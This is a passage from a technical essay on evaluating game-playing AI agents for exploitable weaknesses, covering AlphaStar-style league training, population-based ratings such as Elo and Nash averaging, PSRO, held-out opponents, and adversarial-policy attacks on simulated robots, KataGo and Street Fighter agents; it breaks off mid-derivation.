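Vinyals and colleagues also calculated the league's Nash equilibrium at different times, treating the choice of which player to send into a match as a game. The equilibrium gave most of its weight to recent players and little to old ones. One player that joined on day 20 was in the equilibrium for five days, until newer players beat it so thoroughly that there was no reason to pick it. This is good evidence that the league wasn't cycling through the same strategies, as self-play can, but it doesn't cover attacks that no league member had discovered.

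In its best-known test, AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official matchmaking service. It played 60 games with each race after 27 days of league training, and another 30 with each after 44 days. Its final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all at Grandmaster level and above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its human opponents could use any strategy they liked, but they didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and couldn't study it from one game to the next. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test doesn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

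Huang, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar in its published games with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets next to the opponent's base early in the game. They blame poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely checked what its opponent was doing and so reacted too late. Although hundreds of exploiters had gone into the league by then, the main agents still hadn't learned to defend reliably against an attack that human players already knew.

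Attacks like this are rare on Battle.net, so they barely lowered AlphaStar's rating, but they would have mattered much more against an opponent who could choose the Cannon Rush every time.

### What people still supplied

Nobody had to judge AlphaStar's strategies during training, because the game's rules determine the winner. People contributed a great deal in other ways, including 971,000 recorded human games, by Han and colleagues' count. The imitation network, trained on these recordings without any reinforcement learning, played better than 84% of ranked humans.

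Human play continued to influence the agents after that. Vinyals and colleagues penalised an agent whenever its action probabilities departed from those of the imitation network. In some games they also gave the main agents a summary of a strategy from a recorded human game and rewarded them for following it. The summary listed the first 20 buildings and units in order, with totals for what the player made over the whole game. The main agents therefore kept practising many human openings, including ones they would otherwise have dropped.

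Vinyals and colleagues measured what each of these contributed, again in the simplified setup. They set a program that never acts at 0 Elo, and the game's built-in very easy opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1020 |
| Adding the penalty for departing from human play | 1400 |
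| Adding the strategy summaries | 1540 |

Without human games, reinforcement learning produced an agent worse than the very easy built-in opponent. The penalty for straying from human play added 380 points, more than both types of exploiter together had added in the earlier comparison. DeepMind concedes that even a strong league would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. So the exploiters searched for weaknesses mostly close to human play, which people had already explored.

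People also limited how fast the agents could act and how they viewed the map. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, and it had to move a camera around the map as a human does. Wünsch told Rock Paper Shotgun that before DeepMind limited its speed, AlphaStar often favoured one kind of unit and ended the game with one perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies soon afterwards. In the simplified setup, raising the speed limit lowered the agents' Elo, and Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have focused on controlling units precisely at the expense of learning different strategies. An exploiter without such limits would also have found weaknesses that no human opponent could have used.

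### A league with less computing power

Han and colleagues at Tencent first tried to copy AlphaStar's league as faithfully as they could. They had 144 graphics processors, compared with DeepMind's 3,072 custom processor cores, and their system generated experience 73 times more slowly. They restricted the game to Zerg against Zerg on one map, and trained one main agent with two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

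The main agent improved, but the league lost its variety. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on an early attack, either a rush with cheap, fast units called Zerglings or a push with sturdier ones called Roaches. The exploiters also produced few kinds of units. An agent from such a league could beat all its opponents after meeting only a small fraction of what StarCraft II players do.

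Han and colleagues traced part of the problem to the exploiters' schedule. At their training speed, an exploiter run as long as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days, and the league would have gained very few players. Shorter runs produced exploiters that were too weak to challenge the main agent, and the gap widened as training continued. The team's imitation network was also worse than DeepMind's, so each reset put an exploiter further behind.

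TStarBot-X, the system Han and colleagues built in response, gets its variety from human games. The team trained the imitation network further on six selections of these games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and used the results as starting points for specialised exploiters. They also let an exploiter starting a new run continue from an earlier one that had won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, since an attack that nearly works may only need more practice. They wrote a few rules of thumb for the main agent, such as building the structures needed to fight aircraft after seeing an enemy aircraft.

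In week-long comparisons, main agents trained with the more varied exploiters were clearly stronger than main agents from the copied league, although the league as a whole was only slightly stronger. After the full 57-day run, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four invited players, two of them Grandmasters. It played only 3 to 13 games on each occasion, so its opponents had limited time to look for weaknesses. The Grandmaster who won a game said it was bad at multitasking.

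The failed copy shows a limit of using exploiters as tests. Beating every exploiter in a league like that one is almost no evidence that a main agent plays well. Someone who sees only the win rates can't tell this league from a good one. She would have to look at what the exploiters tried, and know enough about StarCraft II to notice what was missing.

### Exploiters with assignments

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss against Protoss and trained it for ten days. The exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. Vinyals and colleagues had welcomed a similar decline as a sign that the main agent was robust, but Huang and colleagues suspected that the exploiters were failing to find its weaknesses. An exploiter that explores freely has an enormous number of strategies to try, and as the main agent gets stronger, fewer of them win often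 enough for the exploiter to learn from them.

Their system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters an assignment. Huang and colleagues extracted 193 strategy summaries from human games, like those that AlphaStar's main agents had followed. They tracked how often the main agent won with each one and how closely it managed to follow it. After each reset, an exploiter got one of three settings:

- In 50% of cases it started from the imitation network and had to follow a strategy that the main agent executed badly. The main agent had little experience of such strategies, so it might not know how to answer them.
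- In 30% of cases it started from a copy of the main agent and kept practising one of the strategies with which the main agent won most often. It could then refine that strategy and find weaknesses in the details of the fighting.
- In the remaining 20% it explored freely, as in AlphaStar.

Training an exploiter to follow an unfamiliar strategy was difficult. AlphaStar's reward for following a summary depended on how many changes would turn the agent's list of buildings and units into the prescribed one. An agent could earn much of this reward by making the common items and skipping the unusual ones the strategy depended on. Huang and colleagues changed the reward so that it stopped at the agent's first mistake, and added a training signal that pushed the agent towards the item it had missed.

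They tested the change on six rarely used strategies. With the new method, exploiters that had got everything else right also made the last item on the list between 50% and 80% of the time. With AlphaStar's reward, they never made it for any of the six. An exploiter that can't carry out an attack can't show whether the attack works, and its losses would look the same as losses to a main agent that could counter the attack.

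ROA-Star also trains its agents to predict what the opponent is building and rewards them for useful scouting. Huang and colleagues showed the need for this by training several specialist agents, each with one fixed strategy, and setting them against main agents that had trained for five days. The main agent from their copy of AlphaStar won 54% of its games against one specialist but only 22% against another, which relied on Stalkers. With prediction and scouting added, the main agent won 52% against the Stalker specialist.

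Huang and colleagues then played the ten-day main agents from both leagues against every player that either league had produced, with 100 games for each pairing:

| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against the worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The AlphaStar copy averaged a 70% win rate but lost 99% of its games against one opponent. Neither league found a comparable weakness in ROA-Star. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the exploiters, because the scouting changed at the same time. It also slightly understates AlphaStar's strength, since the copy trained for ten days on far less hardware than the original. But both leagues had the same resources, and the difference in the worst case is much too large to be due to chance.

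Huang and colleagues also tested ROA-Star against opponents who played it repeatedly, which AlphaStar's Battle.net games had not done. Three leading professionals each played it 20 times, in two sessions a week apart. They could study recordings between games, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to try different methods to find weaknesses. Two of them chose a fee that depended on winning. ROA-Star won 12 games against one professional and 10 against each of the others. In two separate short matches against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player in the world, it won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1.

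ROA-Star had the upper hand against all three professionals at the beginning, but its win rate fell as they got to know it and tried more strategies. Huang and colleagues conclude that none of them found a strategy that could beat it consistently, since it never finished below 50%. However, an agent that starts ahead and finishes level at 10–10 must have lost most of the later games. The final scores average over games in which the players were still learning, so they may well understate how exploitable ROA-Star was by the twentieth game.

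## Population-based evaluation: which opponents a strategy is scored against

Population-based evaluation scores an agent by its results against a set of other agents, rather than by its results against one opponent or a human's judgment. The tester has to decide which agents belong in the set and how much each one should count. For example, the ten-day copy of AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against the opponent it did worst against, so it looks strong or weak depending on which opponents the tester counts.

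### Payoff tables and Elo ratings

A payoff table has a row and a column for every agent, and each cell contains the row agent's average payoff, or its win rate, against the column agent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three have an average win rate of 50%. Now suppose somebody adds a copy of C to the pool, perhaps because she saved the same agent twice:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Average without the copy | Average with the copy |
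|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 37% |
| B | 10% | – | 90% | 90% | 50% | 63% |
| C | 90% | 10% | – | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of C | 90% | 10% | 50% | – | – | 50% |

B now looks much better than A, although no strategy has changed and A still beats B nine times out of ten. Duplicates like this are common in practice. AlphaStar's league ended with almost 900 players, all snapshots of only twelve learning agents.

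Elo ratings have the same problem and another one besides. Elo gives each agent a single number, and if agents $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

Without the copy, A, B and C all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match for every pair and is wrong by 40 percentage points for each. With the copy, and if every pair plays equally often, B is rated about 144 points above A. The formula then gives B a 70% chance of beating A, when B actually beats A 10% of the time.

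Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, explain that Elo assumes skill is transitive, so it cannot represent a cycle. They give an example from Go involving two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a program called Zen. The version that used a network to evaluate positions beat the version that used a network to propose moves 70% of the time. The move-proposing version won all its games against Zen, but Zen beat the position-evaluating version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

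One remedy is to give each agent a few extra numbers that describe its place in the cycles. With two extra numbers per agent, Balduzzi and colleagues correctly predicted the favourite in all three pairings. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that people can still manipulate these ratings by adding copies of agents.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' answer to the copying problem is Nash averaging, which lets a game decide how much each opponent counts. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$, and convert it to log-odds:

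$$a_{ij} = \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}.$$

Nash averaging converts win rates to log-odds, so a 90% win rate becomes about 2.2, a 10% win rate becomes −2.2, and an even match becomes 0. It then uses a game in which two players each choose a mixture of agents from the pool, and a player's payoff is the expected log-odds of their agent beating the other player's. This game is zero-sum, so it has an equilibrium mixture. If there are several, Nash averaging uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Agent $i$'s score is its average log-odds against that mixture, $\sum_j a_{ij} w_j$, where $a_{ij}$ is the log-odds of agent $i$ beating agent $j$ and $w_j$ is agent $j$'s weight in the mixture.

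With only A, B and C in the pool, each gets a weight of one third. A's score is $\tfrac{1}{3}(2.2) - \tfrac{1}{3}(2.2) = 0$, and B and C also score 0. After somebody adds the copy, A and B keep their weights of one third, while C and its copy get one sixth each. A's score is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2.2) - \tfrac{1}{6}(2.2) - \tfrac{1}{6}(2.2) = 0,$$

and the others also still score 0. Adding a hundred more copies would only divide C's third into smaller pieces. When one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every agent's score is simply its record against the champion.

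The method also works on tests without an opponent, by treating each task as a player that tries to be difficult. Balduzzi and colleagues reanalysed published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games and found that human players tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that earlier claims of better-than-human performance arose because the collection of games happened to suit the programs.

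These weights have drawbacks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that an agent's score may depend on just a few tasks, however much data is available, and that ignoring copies leaves no way to mark some tasks as more important. Small changes in the table can also shift the weights abruptly. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' three-agent examples, one such change drops an agent's score from 0 to −1.5, the log-odds of winning 18% of games. The guarantee about copies is for two-player zero-sum games, and according to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), it can fail when researchers extend equilibrium-based ratings to other games.

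Nash averaging has a more basic drawback for anyone looking for weaknesses. The 50/30/20 rock-paper-scissors player breaks even against an even mixture of the three moves, so her Nash average is zero, the same as that of a player nobody can exploit. The tester would have to look at her worst result in the table, −0.3 against paper, to see the weakness.

### Comparing whole populations

Relative population performance, the measure DeepMind used to compare AlphaStar's leagues, comes from Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. It's the value of a game in which one side must choose its agent from population $P$ and the other from population $Q$. If $x$ and $y$ are the two sides' equilibrium mixtures and $\phi(i,j)$ is agent $i$'s payoff against agent $j$, then

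$$\text{performance}(P, Q) = \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{j \in Q} x_i \, y_j \, \phi(i,j).$$

Suppose $P$ contains rock and paper, and $Q$ contains all three moves. $P$'s best strategy is to play rock a third of the time and paper the rest, which loses a third of a point per round. Adding copies of rock to $P$ changes nothing, but adding scissors raises its performance to zero. In a transitive game, the measure compares the best agent in each population.

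If $P$ contains only the strategy under test, its relative population performance is its payoff against the opponent in $Q$ that does best against it. In a symmetric game, the negative of this payoff is a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability, and equals it if $Q$ includes a best response. An exploiter test is therefore a special case of population-based evaluation, in which training adds opponents to $Q$ until one beats the strategy badly.

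A population can perform well and still be poor at exposing its opponents' weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues describe populations that all contain a rock, a paper and a scissors, but differ in how reliably each move beats the one it counters. Every population ties with every other, since each can play an unbeatable even mixture. Yet the population with the most reliable paper wins much more against an opponent who always plays rock. In the extreme case, a player that forced a tie in every game would be unbeatable but would never expose a weakness in anyone.

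### Growing a population with best responses

The double oracle algorithm builds a population by repeatedly looking for the best reply to the strategies it already has. An oracle here is a procedure that returns a best response, and each player has one. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of such methods, trace the algorithm to a 2003 paper on planning against an adversary. It works as follows:

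1. Start with one or a few strategies for each player, and fill in the payoff table for every pairing.
2. Solve this small game to get an equilibrium mixture for each player.
3. For each player, find the best response to the other player's mixture, considering every strategy in the full game.
4. If neither best response earns more than the player's current mixture does, stop. Otherwise add the new strategies to the table and go back to step 2.

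In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, the best response is paper. In the game with only rock and paper, both players choose paper, so the best response is then scissors. With all three moves available, the solution is to play each move a third of the time. No reply earns more than zero on average against this strategy, so the algorithm stops.

The stopping rule is sound because step 3 considers every strategy in the full game. If none of them beats the current mixtures, those mixtures are a Nash equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game the algorithm must eventually stop, because each round before the last adds a new strategy to the table. However, *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that in games with many turns and hidden information, the number of rounds can be exponential.

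Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in large games, so *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) approximates them with trained agents. Its method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), starts with an agent that moves at random. In each round, it freezes the existing agents and trains a new neural network by reinforcement learning, drawing the opponent for each game from a mixture of the frozen agents. It then adds the new agent to the population, simulates games to estimate the missing cells of the payoff table, and calculates a new mixture.

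The mixture of opponents doesn't have to be an equilibrium. An agent that trains only against equilibrium opponents never meets the strategies the equilibrium leaves out, and may play badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every known agent a minimum probability of appearing.

In a small poker game with six cards, PSRO's agents won more against a set of fixed opponents than agents trained with neural fictitious self-play, a learning version of fictitious play. But the fictitious self-play agents were less exploitable by the end of training. A tester who scored the agents only against the fixed opponents would have preferred PSRO's, even though they were more exploitable.

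### When training tells the algorithm to stop

If a trained response is much worse than the true best response, the stopping rule can wrongly indicate an equilibrium. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) uses a double oracle method with neural networks to decide which security alerts a defender should investigate. The method stops when neither the attacker's nor the defender's newly trained policy earns more than their current mixture. This happens when the mixtures are in equilibrium, but also when both training runs go badly.

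Rock-paper-scissors shows how bad the error can be. Suppose the population contains only rock and paper, so the current solution is to play paper. If the learner never tries scissors, the best response it finds is paper, which ties. The algorithm then stops and returns a strategy that loses every round to scissors.

The rule still works approximately if each trained response earns within $\eta$ of what the true best response would earn. When the algorithm stops, neither trained response improves on the current mixture, so a true best response can improve on it by at most $\eta$. NashConv is then at most $2\eta$, and exploitability at most $\eta$. But to know $\eta$, a tester would have to know what the true best response earns, and if she could calculate that, she wouldn't need to train a response.

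Bighashdel and colleagues report that the result of such a search has been called a "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium", meaning that "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

In practice, researchers often stop after a fixed number of rounds. This is risky because the solution to the small game doesn't necessarily become less exploitable with each round. Bighashdel and colleagues note that exploitability can rise until the last round. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution loses every game to its best response when the population contains only rock, and still does after paper is added. Exploitability falls from 1 to 0 only when scissors is added. Variants called anytime PSRO avoid the problem by choosing the least exploitable mixture available, whose exploitability can't rise as the population grows.

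### Held-out opponents

An agent meets held-out opponents only in testing, so it can't have adapted to their habits. The Melting Pot test suite uses such opponents systematically. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) divides each test scenario into a substrate (the physical part of the game, such as the map and the rules of movement) and a background population (the other players). Agents may train on the substrate without limit, but they never train against the background population and can't learn during the test. A low score therefore points to trouble with unfamiliar players rather than an unfamiliar map.

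Games in the suite have two to sixteen players, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) typically mixes unfamiliar players with familiar ones. The second version has 50 environments and more than 256 scenarios, according to *marl-jax* (2023), which describes a software library for this kind of training.

The Concordia contest applied the same design to agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of text-based situation, including merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. All the agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code they wrote around it.

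The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers judged the agents on 14 held-out ones. These changed the time and place of the story, the number of players and the background players, most of whom the organisers had written. In some scenarios a single copy of the submitted agent played among background players, and in others its copies were the majority.

The agents scored 0.426 on average, on a scale from 0 for the lowest possible score in a scenario to 1 for the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and the average approached 0.9 in one. Skills such as persuasion, negotiation or coordination each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them. Smith and colleagues ranked the agents with Elo and with several methods from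 voting theory, and the same three agents came out on top each time.

Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to those scenarios, a problem that held-out opponents are meant to reveal. The evidence is weak because the setting changed along with the opponents, and some of the new background players were less cooperative. The contest also rewarded agents mainly for achieving mutual gains, and the model was small even by the standards of the time. None of the organisers' background players was an exploiter trained to beat a particular submission, so a high score would have shown that an agent could handle unfamiliar opponents, but not that it could withstand one trained to beat it.

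### Gaps that a whole population shares

Premise 3, that the opponents tried represent those that matter, is weakest here because all these scores are relative to the population. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a pool that contains only rock and paper. Paper looks better in every respect, but once scissors is added, rock becomes as useful as paper. An agent that seems worthless may always be part of a cycle that the tester has only partly seen, so without further assumptions about the game, a finite population doesn't support strong conclusions about the whole game.

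A population that grows from a single strategy may never find one that beats all its members. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) gives an example in which rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, X, that wins two fifths of a point from each of the others. The example uses rectified Nash, a version of PSRO that trains each agent only against opponents it already beats or ties with. A population that starts with rock adds paper and scissors and then stops growing. Rock trains against scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock, which wins a full point where X would win only two fifths. The same thing happens with paper and scissors, so no agent ever learns X.

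Researchers invented rectified Nash to make populations more diverse. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to reward variety among good agents and ignore agents that merely lose in new ways. Their measure, effective diversity, takes the equilibrium mixture of a population and adds up how much its members win from one another:

$$d = \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j \max(\phi(i,j),\, 0).$$

Rock, paper and scissors have an effective diversity of one third, and adding another copy of scissors doesn't change it. Adding X lowers it to zero, because X then gets all the weight in the equilibrium. In this game, a tester who tried to maximise effective diversity would therefore have a reason to avoid X, the most important opponent. Ordinary double oracle finds X immediately here, because it trains against the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, where each of those three scores zero and X scores two fifths.

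Diversity objectives help in some games. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide a budget among several areas, and the higher bid wins each area. Balduzzi and colleagues tested a version with three areas and ten coins, along with a related game about attracting customers. Rectified Nash produced stronger populations than the alternatives in both games for the same number of training runs. But they measured strength by relative population performance, so the comparison covers only strategies that the tested methods had found.

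The kind of diversity also matters. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) distinguishes agents that act differently from agents that get different results against the same opponents. Two poker players may bet differently and still lose to the same bluff. Bighashdel and colleagues describe another objection, raised in 2023, that widening the range of results in the payoff table doesn't necessarily bring a population closer to equilibrium. The researchers who raised it proposed judging a population by the exploitability of its least exploitable mixture. This is a better target for finding a safe strategy, but calculating it requires a best response from outside the population, which the tester lacks.

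Another reply is to grow several populations independently. Lanctot and colleagues provide some evidence that this produces different agents. They trained pairs of agents in separate runs that differed only in their random seed, then matched the first player from one run with the second player from another. In a game of laser tag, the pair's total score fell by 34%, 63% and 72% on three maps, compared with pairs trained together. In a game about collecting apples and another about reaching a destination, it fell by less than 3%. PSRO-style training reduced the losses in laser tag to between 5.5% and 15%.

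So random seeds alone can give agents very different habits, at least in some games, and a tester should be wary of relying on one run. But the total score adds both players' points together and doesn't show whether an exploiter from a new run would find weaknesses that earlier exploiters missed. Runs that differ only in their seed also share a learning method, and they will probably all miss a strategy that is too hard for that method to discover. In StarCraft II, for example, if one agent gives up on aircraft before learning to use them, agents trained the same way from other seeds will probably give up on them too.

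Human games can supply strategies like these. The best available evidence for any of the three replies comes from StarCraft II. TStarBot-X and ROA-Star both used human games to vary their exploiters, and both produced stronger main agents than copies of AlphaStar's league did, although ROA-Star also had better scouting. The Concordia organisers also drew on human behaviour to write background players that were stubborn, naively generous or willing to cooperate only if others did.

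Opponents based on human play can still have the same gaps as the humans. Solly would probably have looked sound against a panel modelled on the elite players it faced at Liar's Poker, although a small trained exploiter could beat it.

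## What a failed search for a counter-strategy proves

Solly isn't the only strong agent with a weakness that people missed. Researchers have trained exploiters that beat simulated robots, Go programs and fighting-game characters that had looked sound. Earlier opponents had failed to find these weaknesses, which bears on premise 2, that the exploiter is strong enough for its failure to be informative. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is sound, unless there is some reason to think the search would have succeeded against a flawed one.

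### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked neural networks that control simulated robots in two-player contests, such as one in which a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the robots through self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one robot, the victim, and trained an exploiter against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The exploiter had black-box access, meaning it observed the victim's actions but not the network that chose them.

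The exploiter that played the blocker won 86% of its contests, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without any contact. Gleave and colleagues call such a strategy an adversarial policy, because it wins by making the victim act badly rather than by playing well. They confirmed this by hiding the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of its contests against the exploiter, but the ordinary blocker's win rate rose to 78%.

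A blocker that moved at random, or not at all, beat the runner less than 1% of the time. Someone who had tried a few odd opponents by hand would probably have concluded that the runner was robust.

The exploiters did less well at sumo, where a robot loses as soon as it falls. They learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. When one victim tried to tackle the kneeling exploiter, it fell 88% of the time, but two others lost only 62% and 45% of their bouts, less often than they lost to ordinary opponents. The exploiters did poorly against four-legged robots, even though Gleave and colleagues trained five for each victim and kept the best. They suggest this is because a four-legged opponent has fewer joints to put in confusing positions. That's plausible, but the results would look the same if the four-legged robots had weaknesses that this training method couldn't find.

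Gleave and colleagues also tried to repair the runner by training it against the exploiter. The exploiter's win rate fell to around 10%. But a new exploiter, trained against the repaired runner, won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over it.

### The attack on KataGo

The robots weren't especially good at their sports, and stronger agents might have fewer weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo, which had learned through self-play, was the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them and try to control more of the board than their opponent. It searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in "visits".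 At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues had grey-box access to KataGo, meaning they could run its network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Their exploiter used the network to predict KataGo's replies while it searched for its own moves. The exploiter started from random play and trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later versions and versions that searched more.

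The first exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass while the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Training the exploiter took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they trained an exploiter against the patched version, it found a second weakness, unrelated to passing.

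In this second attack, the exploiter lures KataGo into building a loop of stones, then surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Human amateurs easily beat the exploiter, but it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take KataGo over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

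Wang and colleagues estimated that training this exploiter took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later put the figure at 10%.

People could use the attack without the special access that the exploiter needed to find the weakness. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same attack against several leading Go programs.

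KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before them. Most of those users weren't trying to break KataGo, but a track record like that would normally reassure people, and it hadn't revealed a flaw that makes KataGo lose nearly every game when an opponent exploits it.

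### Repairing KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the loop attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original exploiter lost all 50 games against the new KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further, using about half as much computing power as its original training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

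Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was the developer's own, which had run for another year and now included more positions. The second was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's, to test whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness.

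They trained new attackers against every defended program:

| Defended program | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
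| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Loop attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits, so all these KataGo settings are well above human level. The vision transformer needs about 32,768 visits to reach top human level. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer only briefly, so training its attacker took more computing power than training the transformer itself.

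The defences easily stopped old attacks. They also made new ones less reliable or meant they took more compute, especially when the defended program searched more, but none stopped a new attacker from finding something that worked. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Most of the other attacks were variants of the loop. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says that the attack on the vision transformer and one of the attacks on the nine-round program still rely on loops. People find the variants equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on one variant didn't carry over to the next.

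The newest KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Training the network on the attacks cut successful attacks at its weakest point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker, trained from scratch, then found a weak point that the first had not used.

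### Exploiters in Street Fighter

The robots and the Go programs all learned through self-play or something close to it. Wang and colleagues suggested that agents trained against a population of opponents might be more robust. The Cannon Rush had already beaten AlphaStar's population-trained agents, but a benchmark for fighting games allows a more direct comparison of the two approaches.

*FightLadder* (2024) used five methods to train agents to play Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the same character. It then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained an exploiter against each one with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, until the exploiter stopped improving. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reprints these results unchanged, so they describe the methods as of 2024.

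The figures below are for agents playing on the left and right of the screen. Every method except the first row's started from or built on an agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent:

| Training method | Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning independently | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
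| The same, with one learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

*FightLadder* calls the exploiter's win rate "exploitability", so an even match would score about 50%, not zero. It concludes that methods such as league training and PSRO make agents more robust. These methods did better than training against the built-in opponent alone, but so did independent learning, which averaged about the same exploiter win rate as league training with less than a tenth of the training steps. The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs, which reached 5 percentage points.

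The Elo ratings differ far more. The best league agent on the left led the best independent agent on the right by over 500 points, which predicts that it would win about 95% of their games. The exploiter beat both more than nine times out of ten. Human players could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment. So an agent can become much stronger against the other agents in a pool and remain almost as easy to exploit.

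### How much a failure lowers the probability

Suppose an exploiter fails. The probability that the strategy still has a serious weakness depends on how likely a weakness was beforehand, and on how likely the exploiter was to find it. Call the first probability $p$ and the second the detection rate, $d$. A tester can replay a win to rule out luck, so assume that the exploiter never reports a weakness that isn't there. If there is a weakness, the search fails with probability $1-d$, and if there isn't one it always fails. By Bayes' rule,

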